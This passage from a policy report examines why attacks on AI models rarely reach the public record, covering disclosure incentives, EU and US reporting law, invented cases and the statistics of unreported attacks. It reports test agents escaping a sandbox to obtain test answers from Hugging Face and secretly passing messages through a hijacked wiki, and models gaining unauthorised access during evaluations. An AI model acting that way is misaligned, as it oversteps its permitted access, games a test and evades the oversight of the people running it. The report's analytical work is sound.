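All the incidents had already appeared in a public database, usually through the press, so the study shows how rarely companies add their own account to a case that others have made public. It doesn't show how often they keep quiet about attacks that nobody else has noticed, but they are unlikely to be more forthcoming about those. In many cases the companies had no duty to mention the event, because that duty depends on what a reasonable investor would consider important, and one wrong answer from a chatbot rarely affects a large company's value.

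General warnings have still become common. The share of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, that named AI as an important risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a study which found that share prices fell less after an incident if the company had already disclosed the risk. A vague warning may therefore lower *C* without revealing any attack. Similarly, after the SEC issued guidance on conventional cybersecurity in 2011, companies began to describe cyber risks whether or not they were especially exposed, and the descriptions became less useful for predicting breaches.

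### How AI vendors receive reports from outsiders

Outside researchers sometimes discover a weakness before the company does, and they need somewhere to report it. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* examined the policies of 264 companies that sell AI products, chosen from Gartner's market lists. The researchers sorted the companies into three groups:

- 46 were proactive. Their policies explained which AI problems they would accept reports about. Many of these companies develop models.
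- 115 were silent. They accepted reports of security flaws but did not mention AI. Many of them sell applications built on generative AI.
- 103 were restrictive. Of these, 96 had no channel for reporting flaws at all, and the other seven had one but rejected reports about AI.

Even the policies that covered AI did not accept reports of every kind of attack. They treated model extraction as in scope 90% of the time, altered inputs 80% and prompt injection 71%, but jailbreaks only 27%. A company may have good reasons to exclude jailbreaks, which are common, hard to fix permanently and often harmless. A firm that paid for each report could spend a lot of money and learn little.

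These policies cover weaknesses that researchers report to a company, not attacks that the company reports to the public. A company could welcome researchers and never publish their reports. But a restrictive or silent policy makes it more likely that the company never hears of a weakness, or that a report reaches support staff who don't know how to handle it. Nicholas Boucher and colleagues received little response when they told the makers of several commercial language products that invisible characters could disrupt those products, and most of the makers did not fix the problem at the time.

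A researcher whose report a company rejects can still publish the finding. The public then hears about an outsider's demonstration. The company's logs might show whether anyone had used the weakness in a real attack, but the company keeps them private.

### Those who profit from publicity

Some organisations gain more from disclosing an attack than they lose. A laboratory that announces it has caught and stopped an attacker appears vigilant, and its model appears valuable if rivals went to great trouble to copy it. *B* can then be larger than *C*, which makes disclosure worthwhile even if the attack would otherwise have stayed secret. Anthropic's voluntary reports on extraction campaigns fit this description. They also supported its argument for tighter controls on the sale of AI chips to China. The accusations may still be correct. However, the same laboratory would have much less reason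 to announce an extraction campaign that it had failed to notice for a year.

Threat reports also let companies choose what to reveal. In November 2025, Anthropic described a campaign in which Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its coding tool against about 30 organisations, which was a crime committed with a model rather than an attack on one. The Express Tribune noted that the company had published a detailed narrative but not the technical data others would need to confirm it fully, and that the victims' names remained unknown. Other security teams could learn from the narrative but would have little to search for in their own logs.

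Warnings about a model can also work as advertising. After outsiders gained unauthorised access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos in April 2026, a commentator told Fortune (2026) that China had probably already breached it. The commentator was unsure how much of the model's supposed danger was real and how much was marketing.

A company can find it easier to disclose a problem after another company has done so. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during tests, and encouraged other laboratories to carry out similar reviews. These were intrusions by models rather than attacks on them, but the same incentive applies to reporting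 both. The first company to admit a problem may look uniquely careless, so it is easier to go second and present the admission as part of a responsible industry practice.

Security companies have an even stronger motive to publish, because the attacks they publicise usually affect someone else's product. The demonstration with calendar invitations brought attention to SafeBreach and left Google to deal with the flaw. For the company that publishes, *C* is close to zero and *B* may include new customers. This helps explain why exercises outnumber real incidents three to one among MITRE's recent case studies. A security company can publish its own demonstration whenever it likes, but usually needs a client's permission to describe a real attack on that client.

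Organisations gain from publicising some attacks but not others, so the public record is selective as well as sparse. It overrepresents attacks that a laboratory stopped, attacks by foreign rivals, and striking demonstrations by companies with something to sell. Nobody has a comparable reason to report a successful attack on an insurer's claims model that the insurer carelessly allowed and discovered late.

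## What the law requires to be reported, and where reports go

A legal duty to report can change a company's decision to stay silent, because hiding an attack then risks a fine as well as embarrassment. But the duty has to cover the attack. Most new AI laws require a report when someone suffers harm, such as an injury or a power cut. Older computer security laws more often require one after a compromise, meaning that an outsider has read, changed or taken something without permission.

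Suppose a thief copies a model's weights in March, and someone uses the copy to injure people in November. A law that requires companies to report compromises would require a report in March, when other companies could still check their systems for the same thief. If the law requires them to report only harm, no report is due until November, and then only if somebody connects the injuries with the theft.

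Reporting rules triggered by harm keep the number of reports manageable, and a company can notice harm without recognising that an attack caused it. Rules triggered by compromise give earlier warning, but only of compromises that the company detects. If the definition of compromise is too broad, companies would also have to report every prompt injection that a filter blocked.

### High-risk systems in the European Union

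Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- a death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Sidhu and colleagues note that the definition of a serious incident mainly covers harm that has already happened and leaves out near misses. A backdoor that nobody has used doesn't qualify, however dangerous it could become. The definition also doesn't mention attackers.

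Under *Article 73*, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. The provider has 15 days in most cases, 10 days after a death, and 2 days after a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement of EU law. These periods start when the provider, or in some cases the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident. The first report may be incomplete. The provider must then investigate, and it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. This rule could preserve a poisoned model that engineers would otherwise overwrite.

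A provider must report a serious incident even if it can't prove that anyone attacked the system. According to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*, the Commission's draft guidance counts misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy as possible incidents or malfunctions. If a poisoned medical model misses tumours and patients die, the provider must report the deaths even if it believes the model simply made mistakes. The authority would then receive a report of a malfunction and might never learn that an attack caused it.

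The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reporting duty as an early warning system that helps authorities spot harmful patterns. But the duty applies only after harm has occurred, so reports cannot protect the people harmed first.

Sources disagree about when Article 73 starts to apply. Pustozerova and colleagues give 2 August 2026. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives December 2027 and August 2028, the same later dates as for the Act's logging rules. The confusion arises because the EU's 2026 amendment postponed only the first three sections of Chapter III, and Article 73 is in Chapter IX.

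The later dates are probably right in practice, because the postponed sections contain the rules that decide which systems are high-risk. The amendment also exempts high-risk systems already on the market when those rules start, unless their design changes significantly. A system sold today may therefore never come under Article 73 if its maker does not significantly change its design. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030.

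Most AI systems will fall outside the high-risk rules. In its FAQ, the European Commission cites an estimate, made while it was preparing the Act, that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements under it.

### The largest general-purpose models

Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" have had a separate duty to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", under a rule reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act also covers developers outside Europe that place models on the EU market.

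Article 55 sets no deadline in days, but the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) does. Developers can sign the code to help demonstrate compliance. The table compares the code's deadlines with those for high-risk systems.

| Event | High-risk systems (Article 73) | Largest models (Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
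| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | no duty unless it causes a listed harm | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) summarises what signatories must do after the first report. They must send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports must cover the chain of events, the model's involvement, the harm, the root cause and the corrective measures. Signatories must also look for incidents in media reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and outsiders a clear way to report them.

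Of the new AI rules, the five-day deadline most clearly requires developers to report a compromise. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* confirms that it covers the exfiltration of weights, even if nobody has been injured. But the deadline comes from the Code, while the Act itself defines serious incidents by their harm. A developer that hasn't signed the Code could argue that a theft isn't reportable until someone misuses the weights. The AI Office could reply that losing the weights is itself serious harm to the developer's property.

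Developers may also worry that a report will incriminate them. Article 55 requires them to protect their models with adequate cybersecurity, and a report of stolen weights gives the regulator a reason to ask whether they did. The Commission has tried to reduce this worry by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

### American states and Congress

According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the EU had adopted mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI by July 2025. Three American states have since passed laws of their own. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that all three define a "critical safety incident"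 identically. It must be one of the following:

1. unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
2. harm from a catastrophic risk, which means death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage;
3. loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
4. a model's use of deception against its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

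The first category describes two attacks on models, stealing weights and editing them to plant a backdoor. Both count only if somebody is hurt, so a developer could lose its best model to a foreign intelligence service and have no duty to tell any of the three states.

New York's legislature originally passed a broader version. It would have covered stolen weights if the theft showed an increased risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The final version adopted California's definition, which depends on injury rather than risk. Arnold and Llerena want lawmakers to make model theft reportable even when it has caused no harm.

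In California, developers report to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York allows 72 hours. Arnold and Llerena observe that the state laws require little more than the date and a brief summary, so even a report of a theft might reveal little about how it was done. California also exempts the reports from its public records law, and the public will see only an annual summary without names.

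One bill in Congress would require AI companies to report dangerous behaviour by their models, such as attempts to evade human oversight (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). A Senate proposal would require companies to show that they had taken reasonable steps to prevent harm. No federal law of either kind had passed by early December 2026.

### Older laws on data, infrastructure and investors

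Attacks on models can also trigger data breach laws that don't mention models. Under the GDPR, a personal data breach is a security failure that leads to the loss, alteration, or unauthorised disclosure of personal data. The organisation must tell the data protection authority within 72 hours unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk, and it must also tell those people if the risk is high. All 50 American states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information, as Merken and Scarcella explain.

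The EU's NIS2 directive requires essential services such as energy, transport and hospitals to send a first warning of a significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. An incident can count as significant if it is capable of causing severe disruption or financial loss, so a report may be due before any harm occurs. Banks follow a similar law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act. In the United States, a 2022 law requires operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency within 72 hours, though the duty depends on detailed rules from the agency.

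From 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of software and connected devices to report a vulnerability in their product within 24 hours of learning that an attacker is exploiting it. The law defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. That might include a classifier's blind spot, but lawmakers wrote the rule with ordinary software in mind.

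The SEC requires companies whose shares trade in the United States to publicly disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. Few other reporting duties put an account directly on the public record.

### Five invented cases

The table below applies these rules to five invented attacks. It assumes that the companies operate in both the EU and the United States, that the postponed parts of the AI Act already apply, and that the developers in the third and fifth cases have signed the Code of Practice.

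1. A bank discovers that an attacker poisoned its fraud detector, which then let through €2 million in fraudulent payments.
2. An attacker disguises a malicious program so that a security company's malware classifier accepts it. The program locks a hospital's files and delays operations for a day.
3. A thief copies the weights of a leading model, and nobody has been hurt.
4. Instructions hidden in an email make a clinic's AI assistant send 5,000 patients' records to a stranger.
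5. A competitor uses 20,000 fraudulent accounts to collect 20 million answers from a model and trains its own model on them.

| Case | Who must report, and to whom | Would the public learn of it? |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned fraud detector | the bank, to its financial supervisor if the incident is major, and to clients whose money it affects | perhaps of the fraud, but probably not of the poisoning |
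| Evaded malware classifier | the hospital, to the national cybersecurity authority and probably the data protection authority; possibly the security company | probably of the locked files, but not of the evasion |
| Stolen weights | the developer, to the EU AI Office within five days | only through a leak, a voluntary announcement or a notice to investors |
| Prompt injection that leaks records | the clinic, to the data protection authority within 72 hours and to the patients | probably of the leak, but perhaps not of its cause |
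| Large-scale extraction | probably nobody | only if the developer announces it |

The AI Act doesn't require a report in the first case, because its list of high-risk uses includes models that assess people's creditworthiness but expressly excludes models that detect financial fraud. The bank's duty to report comes from financial law, and its supervisor would keep the report confidential. Clients would learn of their losses, which they may already have known about.

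In the second case, the hospital knows that malicious software got in, but it may not know that the attacker disguised the program to fool a model. Only the security company could discover that, by examining the file. The company might then have to report it under the Cyber Resilience Act, if the classifier's mistake counts as an exploited vulnerability. If another layer of protection had stopped the program, the hospital would have suffered no disruption and had much less to report.

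The developer in the third case has a duty to report in Europe but not under the three state laws. If its shares trade in the United States, it may also have to inform investors. Most people would probably consider the theft of a leading model to be material, but the developer is the first to judge whether it is.

The clinic in the fourth case has the clearest duty to report, because the attack exposed personal data. It must describe the nature of the breach, but a statement that "an automated system sent records to an unauthorised recipient" could be accurate without mentioning prompt injection. The case might then be missing from a database of attacks on models, even though 5,000 people know about it.

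Extraction doesn't clearly fit any of these categories. The competitor used the model's normal interface, took no weights and saw no personal data. The developer might consider 20,000 fraudulent accounts a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code, but the Code's wording fits a break-in better. The public therefore depends on announcements like Anthropic's, which companies make when it suits them.

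### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face

One incident shows how uncertain the EU reporting duty can be. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, the models broke into ordinary computer systems. The models were the attackers, not the targets, but the incident raises the same legal questions as an attack on an unreleased model would.

Arnold and Llerena describe how AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share models and datasets, to obtain the answers to a test they were taking. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a model that OpenAI had not released. Researchers had turned off the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests and had confined the agents to an environment without internet access, but the agents used a previously unknown software flaw to get online. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July,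 and OpenAI disclosed its own role five days later.

Whether OpenAI had to report the break-in to the AI Office depends first on the harm it caused. Nobody was injured, and Arnold and Llerena describe the financial damage as limited. The break-in therefore fits the Act's four kinds of harm poorly, unless it counts as serious harm to property or a breach of rights over personal data. It fits the Code better, because the Code sets a deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches and OpenAI has signed it.

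The other difficulty is that the model most responsible had never been released. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that Article 55's duties begin once a developer places a model on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before that point.

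The reporting duty may also cover incidents before release, because *Recital 115* of the Act refers to serious incidents caused by the "development or use" of a model, and development normally comes before release. However, a recital only helps courts interpret a law and creates no duty itself. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says a model can also count as being on the market when its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Purely internal use is an exception, but not for models with systemic risk. OpenAI could still argue that testing a system doesn't put it into service.

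Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the incident was reportable, but that future ones may not be. OpenAI disclosed it to the AI Office. The American state laws probably didn't require a report. Arnold and Llerena think only the category for deceptive models is relevant, and they doubt that the incident met all its conditions, particularly that it materially increased catastrophic risk.

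The uncertainty about unreleased models also matters for weight theft. A developer's newest model may be the most valuable one to steal, and it stays inside the company for weeks or months before release. If Article 55 doesn't apply until release, the model could be stolen during that time without triggering the Act's reporting duty.

OpenAI also filed an EU report about a second incident, in which its agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and used about 18,000 posts to pass messages to one another. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that the report had arrived but wouldn't say when, so outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI filed it "without undue delay". According to TNW, outside researchers found the activity, not OpenAI or the AI Office. The agents' posts were on a public website, but an attacker who extracts a model's abilities or plants a backdoor would leave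 much less for outsiders to find.

### Voluntary channels

Companies can also voluntarily report attacks that no law requires them to report. In October 2024, MITRE opened a channel for sharing AI incidents, which it developed with more than 15 companies. Members submit incidents in confidence and receive anonymised accounts of other members' incidents. MITRE doesn't appear to publish the number of submissions, so outsiders can't tell how often members use the channel.

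In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, announced that its members had agreed to share information about threats and weaknesses. An insurer whose claims model is behaving strangely isn't a member and would not benefit directly.

Many industries have an information sharing and analysis centre, where competitors exchange warnings about attacks. The American government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for one devoted to AI. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, still treat dedicated, trusted sharing systems as something to build. They consulted more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society, who ranked information sharing sixth among AI security priorities for cost-effectiveness and second for importance, behind only a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage by other countries.

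ETSI has worked on a common format for describing AI incidents, so that reports from different organisations can be compared. A format doesn't oblige anyone to send a report, and it captures only the information it has fields for. *Mind the Gap* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) examined a similar format from the OECD and found 29 fields, on matters such as who was harmed and how, but none for the attacker or the weakness exploited.

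### Why software catalogues fit models badly

Security teams have a successful system for sharing information about flaws in ordinary software. Since 1999, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue has given each publicly known flaw its own number. A typical flaw affects a particular version of one program. The researcher who finds it tells the manufacturer, the manufacturer writes a fix, and customers learn from the catalogue entry which version to replace. Bieringer and colleagues argue that almost every step works differently for models.

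Weaknesses in machine learning models are usually known already. Altered inputs can fool almost any classifier, so security teams would learn nothing new from an entry stating that a certain image classifier is vulnerable to evasion. They need to know which weaknesses attackers exploit and how, so Bieringer and colleagues want reports to concentrate on real attacks.

Attacks that use malicious inputs to a machine learning model could be far more numerous than software flaws, because an attacker needs only a new input rather than a new bug. A service that receives ten malicious queries a day would have 3,650 incidents a year if each counted separately. Companies currently assign a team of engineers, lawyers and press officers to a serious software flaw, and they couldn't do that for ten incidents a day.

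The usual practice of keeping a flaw secret until the manufacturer fixes it doesn't work if there is no reliable fix. Bieringer and colleagues suggest that companies collect malicious inputs and share them in batches, which everyone can use to train their next models. This would spread the work of defending models across companies, but an attacker who slipped examples into a batch could poison every model trained on it.

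Outsiders also struggle to verify a report. Anyone can test a flaw in a published program, but a company may refuse to share the model and data involved in an attack because they are trade secrets. One solution is to identify the cause and reproduce it on a public model. For example, if a certain string of characters makes a company's language model repeat private training data, researchers can try similar strings on an open model. This works only if the company has identified the cause correctly, which is often the hardest part.

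The severity of a weakness depends on where a company uses the model. An attack that makes a vision model confuse red with green is dangerous in a car but only a nuisance at a supermarket checkout that identifies apples. Because developers adapt the same model for many products, a single severity score would mislead most of the people who rely on it.

Existing reporting methods can be adapted to some attacks on AI agents, so Bieringer and colleagues go too far in concluding that adapting them is "doomed to fail". Pustozerova and colleagues list four flaws in AI assistants that already have CVE numbers, including EchoLeak, which affected Microsoft's Copilot. In such cases the manufacturer is responsible for the flaw and can fix it by changing what the assistant is allowed to read or send, even if the model can still be tricked. The CVE catalogue is much less suited to weaknesses in the weights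 themselves, as with evasion and poisoning, or to attacks that use a model as its maker intended, as in extraction.

The proposed remedy is an independent organisation that oversees AI security reporting and advises the companies involved. It could decide whether stealing a model by copying its files belongs in the same category as stealing it through millions of queries. According to Bieringer and colleagues, practitioners often treat the two alike because both result in a leaked model, but they require completely different defences.

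### Leaks, false reports and the example of aviation

A confidential report can still leak, which poses the same risks to trade secrets and security as public disclosure. Pustozerova and colleagues consulted experts who warned of such leaks and of attacks on the reporting system. An intruder who got into a central collection of reports would find the weaknesses of many companies.

Attackers could also send false reports, either to damage a competitor or to hide a real report among hundreds of fake ones. Even an honest company may submit false evidence if a compromised agent wrote the log. Checking where each report came from reduces the first two risks but makes it harder to offer anonymity.

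Supporters of incident reporting often point to aviation, which has collected confidential reports for half a century. On 1 December 1974, an airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly avoided crashing. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach other airlines.

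The American government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes names and other identifying details and publishes the lessons. If a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and files a report within ten days, the aviation regulator will normally not impose a penalty, though this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. The system has received more than two million reports.

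Similar protection would reduce the legal risk and embarrassment of disclosure for AI companies. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymise some of their reports, so that they don't suffer for uncovering problems. Protection would also help companies report near misses, such as a backdoor they removed before anyone used it. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI.

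Anonymity is harder to provide in AI than in aviation. Thousands of pilots might have misread the same instruction, but only a handful of companies have a model with hundreds of millions of users, so a report of an attack on such a model leaves few companies to consider. An engineer who reports a poisoned model also reveals an employer's secret, whereas a pilot reports a personal mistake. A promise not to fine the company wouldn't protect the engineer from being fired.

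An even greater difference is that an attacker is involved. NASA can describe a confusing runway sign without making the problem worse, but publishing a weakness in a model can attract new attackers. A reporting system for AI would therefore need to delay or withhold some kinds of technical detail that an aviation system can publish, perhaps sharing them only with companies that can act on them.

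Aviation combines voluntary reports with mandatory ones. Airlines must report accidents, and independent investigators examine the wreckage. A confidential channel for AI could likewise work alongside a legal duty to report serious compromises, such as stolen weights. The penalty waiver would need limits, or a company could escape responsibility for careless security by reporting the theft that resulted.

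Although its database holds two million reports, NASA warns against using it to work out how often a problem occurs, because pilots choose whether to report and nobody knows how many don't.

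## Whether an absence of reports is evidence of an absence of attacks

A count of reported attacks on models has the same weakness as NASA's count of pilots' reports, but it can still be useful. An absence of reports is good evidence of an absence of attacks only if attacks would probably have been detected and reported, just as a silent smoke alarm is good evidence that there is no fire only if the alarm works.

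In a 2009 paper, the philosopher Elliott Sober examined the slogan "absence of evidence isn't evidence of absence". One example is a fossil halfway in form between two species. If finding one would be evidence that the species share an ancestor, then failing to find one is evidence that they don't. That evidence may be extremely weak, since few animals leave fossils and people have dug up only some of those. Sober measures the strength of evidence with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another.

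For attacks on models, the observation is that the public record contains no reports. Bayes' rule gives

odds of attacks after the silence = odds before × (chance of silence if attacks happened / chance of silence if none happened).

If no attacks happened, and nobody reports attacks that never took place, the chance of there being no reports is 1. If *n* attacks happened, and each independently had a chance *r* of being publicly reported, the chance of there being no reports is (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

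### A hundred attacks and no reports

Suppose companies keep a trace of 30% of attacks, flag 10% of the kept traces, recognise half of the flagged ones as attacks and disclose 20% of those. To keep the example short, assume that every attack leaves some trace and that every disclosed attack reaches a database. Then

*r* = 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.003,

and about one attack in 333 becomes public. The chance that a hundred attacks leave no report at all is 0.997¹⁰⁰, or about 74%. Someone who began with even odds between no attacks and a hundred should, after hearing nothing, still put the chance of a hundred at about 43%.

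The absence of reports does make very large numbers of attacks unlikely. By the rule of three, if more than about 3/*r* attacks had happened, which here is 1,000, the chance of hearing about none of them would have been below 5%. With a reporting probability of 0.3, the absence of reports would be much stronger evidence, because a hundred attacks would have practically no chance of all going unreported.

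| Assumption | *r* | Chance that 100 attacks leave no report | Silence excludes more than about |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four chances half as large | 0.0002 | 98% | 16,000 attacks |
| The example above | 0.003 | 74% | 1,000 attacks |
| All four chances twice as large | 0.048 | 0.7% | 60 attacks |
| Attacks that are hard to miss | 0.3 | almost 0 | 10 attacks |

These inputs are invented, because nobody has measured them. As the first three rows show, an analyst who misjudges each step by a factor of two, always in the same direction, misjudges the reporting probability by a factor of 16.

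In this example, a law that made companies disclose every attack they recognised would by itself raise *r* only to 0.015. An absence of reports would still be compatible with up to about 200 attacks.

Each probability in the multiplication applies only to cases that passed the previous step, so a researcher can't simply multiply figures from separate surveys. If 30% of companies keep traces, 10% of all companies review them, and every company that reviews traces also keeps them, then 10% of companies do both, not 3%. The reporting probability would then be 0.01 instead of 0.003.

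Attacks by the same person or group aren't independent either. A spammer who uses one trick a hundred times may go undetected every time, or a single discovery may expose all hundred attempts. In the extreme case, the attacks all stay hidden or all come out together. If each attack has a probability *r* of being reported, the chance of no report is then 1 − *r*, however many attacks there are. With *r* at 0.3, a hundred attacks by one group would produce no report 70% of the time. Repetition can also help defenders, as it did when Anthropic linked the accounts used for extraction.

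MITRE's catalogue gained about half a dozen real attacks on models in just over three years. If one attack in 333 becomes public, six reports would mean about 2,000 attacks, and if 30% do, about 20. Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing what share of attacks become public, because chance variation in a count of six would only widen the first estimate to between about 730 and 4,400 and the second to between 7 and 44.

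### Claims that no observation can refute

When attacks are unlikely to be reported, anyone convinced that they are common can explain away every year without reports by saying that the attackers hid well. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, analysed this kind of reasoning in computer security generally. A successful attack shows that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure, because a successful attack may still come.

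Herley mentions using a password of six lowercase letters at a large online shop for fifteen years without trouble. That neither proves the password safe nor refutes the warning that somebody will guess it, since that could still happen later. Security advice therefore tends to accumulate, because a new attack can justify adding a defence but a period without trouble never justifies dropping one.

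Comparing people who use a defence with people who don't may not settle the question. If both groups fare equally well, the defence may be useless, attackers may have found an easier way in, or the attack may be too rare to show up. By the rule of three, a researcher would have to watch 3 million users for a year without seeing a case before concluding that the attack hits fewer than one in a million users a year.

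Herley's argument assumes that people recognise a bad outcome when it happens. They often don't when a model is attacked, so the problem is worse than in the password example, where the owner would probably notice a stranger's purchases.

Herley's remedy is to state what would show a claim to be wrong. Nothing a bank might see could disprove the claim that someone has secretly tampered with its fraud model. A more useful claim is that someone poisoned last month's training data badly enough to lower the model's accuracy by three percentage points. That claim is false if the previous version of the model does no better on this month's payments. A claim about undetected attacks in general needs to be similarly specific, such as by stating a minimum number of attacks and a minimum probability that an attack is reported.

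### Which silences are informative

The probability that an attack is reported varies greatly between kinds of attack. If hidden text on a popular website made thousands of AI agents empty their users' bank accounts, the victims would complain. Even if each of 1,000 victims had only a 1% chance of prompting a public account of the theft, the chance of at least one such account would be above 99.99%. The lack of any such report is therefore strong evidence that no attack like this has happened.

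The same applies to attackers who want an audience, like the users who corrupted Tay. But a visible loss can be recorded as something other than an attack on a model, as when a clinic reports a data leak but not the prompt injection that caused it. A lack of reported attacks on models is therefore stronger evidence against large unexplained losses than against known losses with a hidden cause.

A backdoor that nobody has triggered causes no loss and prompts no complaint. It is almost certain to go unreported unless someone finds it by inspecting the weights, so there would be almost no reports whether there were no such backdoors or a thousand. Quiet evasion of a fraud detector is similar. A lack of reports of model extraction is informative only where a provider has the staff and data to look for it. If Anthropic said it had searched and found no extraction campaigns this month, that would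 be some evidence that there were none. A small company that has never compared its customers' accounts would find none whether or not any had occurred.

Sober also discusses a fishing example from the physicist Arthur Eddington, in which a net's holes are too big to hold small fish. Its catch contains only large fish, whatever lives in the lake. Reports of attacks can be skewed in a similar way. Suppose 10 conspicuous attacks each have a 0.5 probability of being reported, and 990 quiet attacks each have a probability of 0.001. On average, the record would contain five conspicuous attacks and about one quiet one. A reader might conclude that most attacks on models are conspicuous, when 99% of them were quiet.

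### Attackers with cheaper methods

There may also be few reports because few attackers target models. Criminals want money or access, and a classifier's wrong output is useful to them only if it helps them get one or the other. If a phishing campaign costs $500 and works one time in ten, each success costs $5,000. If a tailored attack on a model takes $20,000 of expert work and succeeds half the time, each success costs $40,000. A criminal comparing these costs would choose phishing, even if the attack on the model were certain to work.

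This explanation does not require hidden attacks, and it fits the practitioner surveys, in which ordinary break-ins outnumbered attacks on models. The absence of reports hardly helps to decide between this explanation and the alternative. At the invented reporting probability of 0.003 per attack, having no reports is only about 1.35 times as likely with no attacks as with a hundred. Better evidence has to come from people who have looked at what attackers do.

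*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known attempt to answer this question. A gradient measures how each small change to an input would shift a model's answer, and most academic attacks on image classifiers depend on it. The researchers first searched the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 1,600 reports. The word "evasion" produced two results and "adversarial machine learning" six. They then studied three cases using information from companies or organisers.

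The first case is Facebook's system for stopping spam, which has four layers. The first layer checks for automated activity, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for accounts that behave like spammers. Only the last layer examines the content, which is where the image and text classifiers that academics study are mostly used. Someone who posts a thousand slightly different pictures to learn what gets through will probably be stopped at the first layer for posting so many. A blocked spammer also doesn't learn which layer was responsible, and the same post can get different responses at different times. An attack that works on a single model in a laboratory may therefore be useless against the whole system.

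For the second case, a security company gave the researchers access to the logs of its phishing page detector. In July 2022 the detector processed hundreds of thousands of pages and gave uncertain results for 9,174 that imitated the 40 most popular targets. The researchers looked through about 4,600 of these until they found 100 that might have been built to fool the detector. Those pages used simple tricks, often several at once.

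| Trick | Pages (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropped picture | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| A different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |

Phishers have used some of these tricks for decades. None of the tricks requires a gradient, but Apruzzese and colleagues accept that they can't rule out that attackers used one, because a blurred logo looks much the same whether an algorithm or a person chose the blur. In the slides for a 2023 talk, they said they couldn't yet prove that real attackers compute gradients.

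This study found about 100 likely cases of evasion by checking half of one month's uncertain pages at one company. People often cite it as evidence that attacks on models are rare, which is a broader claim than the study supports. Blurring a logo so that a classifier misreads it is evasion, whatever method the attacker used. MITRE's catalogue lists the study's altered-logo case as one incident. The sample left out every page that the detector had confidently accepted as harmless, which is where the most successful evasions would be.

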